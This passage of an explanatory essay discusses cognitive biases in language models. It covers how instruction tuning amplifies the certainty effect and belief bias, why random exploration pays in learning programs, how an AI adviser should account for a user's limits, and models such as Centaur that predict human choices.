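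Liu and colleagues attribute the similarity between human and model failures to the structure of the tasks and to traits that people and models share. For instance, a hidden pattern may be hard for either to put into words, so trying to state it makes both perform worse. But a person's difficulty may come from a small working memory, and a model that has the whole problem in its context window may not have that difficulty. Human failures predicted model failures in three of six cases, which makes them useful for choosing what to test but a poor basis for changing a model without testing it.

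### Removing biases and adding them

The simplest way to correct a language model's biases is to tell it to make rational decisions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced biases in several families of models, which they tested on a large set of economic and financial experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people. The most advanced large models often answered questions about beliefs rationally without this instruction. On questions about preferences, however, models became more like people as they became larger or more advanced.

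Whether reducing a preference bias improves an agent depends on the bias. Choosing differently because the wording changed is a fault in any agent. Turning down a risky bet may not be, because caution is consistent with expected utility theory. A model made indifferent to risk by a prompt would look more rational on some tests but would serve a cautious investor badly.

Training can also make a model more like people in ways that nobody wanted. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, studied instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of instructions and good responses. One of their tests was for the certainty effect. People often prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities in the second choice by four produces the first choice. If *u* is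 the utility of each sum and winning nothing is worth 0, the certain $3,000 is better when

*u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000),

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *u*(3,000) > 0.2 × *u*(4,000).

Anyone who takes the certain $3,000 should therefore also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000, whatever the two sums are worth to them.

A second test was for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be emeralds. People are more likely to accept it than an argument of the same form about invented objects.

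The table shows bias scores before and after tuning. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction, 0 is no bias, and −1 is the strongest in the opposite direction. The belief scores compare arguments about real things with arguments that use invented words. The figures for OLMo, an open model, come from a later paper, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
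|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci to DaVinci-003) | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 to 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.00 to −0.13 | 0.04 to −0.32 | 0.00 to 0.53 |

The first three models became more biased in the human direction on every test in the table. (Results for decoys, like those in the starling experiments, were mixed.) But a model that answers at random also scores zero, so some of the untuned models may have avoided bias only because they couldn't do the task.

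Removing a bias means bringing its score to zero, so OLMo's negative scores are faults too, like the reversed framing effect in other models. When tuning lowered OLMo's score for valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, its judgments came to depend more on irrelevant content.

In the later paper, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) also investigated where biases come from. They trained OLMo and T5 each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 biases. The pattern of biases depended mainly on the starting model and much less on the instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

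The two findings are compatible. A model may pick up a tendency from its initial training text and show it only after tuning has taught it to answer questions. If so, swapping one general set of instructions for another is unlikely to remove the bias. The experiment used small, old models and didn't test training aimed at a particular bias, so it doesn't rule out such training as a remedy.

### Irrational-looking choices that pay

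Choosing the option with the worse record would look irrational in a single choice, but it can be useful to a machine that is still learning. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two levers, with no information at the start about how often each pays. Lever A pays $1 half the time and lever B pays $1 80% of the time. The program tries each lever once, and A pays while B doesn't, which happens 10% of the time. If it then always pulls the lever with the better average so far, it will never try B again, because B's average stays at zero and A's can never fall that low. It will earn an average of 50 cents per pull, when B would have earned it 80.

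A program that picks a lever at random on 10% of its turns will keep trying B occasionally and will almost certainly discover that B is better. From then on, it will earn an average of 78.5 cents per pull. Each random pull looks like a mistake by the program's own estimates, but the habit earns many times more than it loses. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that random exploration is the most common method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. They add that it is inefficient because the program keeps returning to situations it has already explored.

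The survey also describes a program that learned, without copying people, the human habit of comparing options with one another. Decision theorists often call this habit irrational, but in an experiment by Chen and colleagues it gave better results than calculating each option's value separately when the information was very noisy. The program acquired the habit simply by learning to maximise its total reward. A language model that reads exact prices and quality ratings faces no such noise, so this defence wouldn't apply if a decoy swayed it.

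A machine whose only job is to decide well therefore needs a measure of success, and often a penalty for the time and tokens it uses, rather than a human norm or a description of human thinking. Developers can draw on human psychology for faults to look for and remedies to try, but they have to judge a remedy by whether it improves the machine's decisions.

### Advising people

Advice is different because a person has to carry it out. Suppose a savings plan that requires weekly changes would earn 7% a year, but the user has a 50% chance of giving up and earning 2%. A simpler plan would earn 6%, with a 10% chance that the user gives up and earns 2%. The user's expected return is 4.5% with the first plan and 5.6% with the second. A program should therefore recommend the second plan to this user, even though it should follow the first when investing its own money.

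An adviser therefore needs a description of human limits and a norm that accounts for them. The norm can be the same one the machine would follow, which is to choose the plan with the best expected result given what the agent will actually do. The standard is still human in one important sense, because the relevant limits are the user's, not the machine's.

An adviser's own preferences should affect its advice as little as possible. Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models have more human-like preferences, but these may not suit a user who is much more or less cautious than a typical person. An adviser needs to find out what the user wants and then use accurate beliefs about how to get it. If it has picked up the certainty effect from its training, it may recommend a safe option that the user would reject after seeing the same choice described differently.

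Human-like behaviour can also affect whether people accept a machine's advice, though their trust is not a measure of the advice's quality. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, such behaviour makes people trust a machine more in some settings, but imitating human fallibility can make it seem untrustworthy in others.

### Predicting people

A norm of rationality can make a machine worse at predicting what people will do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large set of real human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people actually made. In the certainty test, for example, such a model might predict that people will take the 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average, although most prefer the certain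 $3,000.

People make the same mistake about one another. When the researchers asked what someone's choice revealed about their preferences, the models' conclusions closely matched those of human participants. A chatbot can therefore seem to understand people very well because it shares their assumptions, even if it predicts their behaviour badly.

Reasoning for longer may not help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on tests of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions, and that limiting the number of tokens reduced the problem.

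Programs that infer what people want often model people as rational apart from random errors. In a common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Someone choosing between options worth 2 and 1 then takes the better one 73% of the time. This works badly when errors are systematic. A smoker who wants to quit may still smoke at nearly every opportunity, and the program would infer that the smoker prefers smoking. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work by Chan and colleagues in which programs that modelled the actual bias did significantly better than programs that treated it as noise.

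In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a general model of human choice, in *Nature*. They built it by further training an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. For almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data more accurately than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

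Critics accept that Centaur predicts many choices but doubt that it explains how people make them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions for some tasks to tell participants to always choose the same option. Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the answers rather than understanding the task.

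These objections matter most to someone using Centaur to find out what people can and can't do, because a species-centred standard based on its memory would be far too demanding for people. The objections matter less to someone who only wants to predict choices in experiments similar to those Centaur learned from.

Even a perfect description of people wouldn't make Centaur a good decision-maker. On the lily-pad puzzle, a model of typical people should often predict "24 days", but a user who wanted the correct answer would need "47 days". An adviser can combine a description of people with correct reasoning. In the savings example, it can use the description to estimate the chance that the user will give up on each plan, then use arithmetic to work out which plan to recommend.
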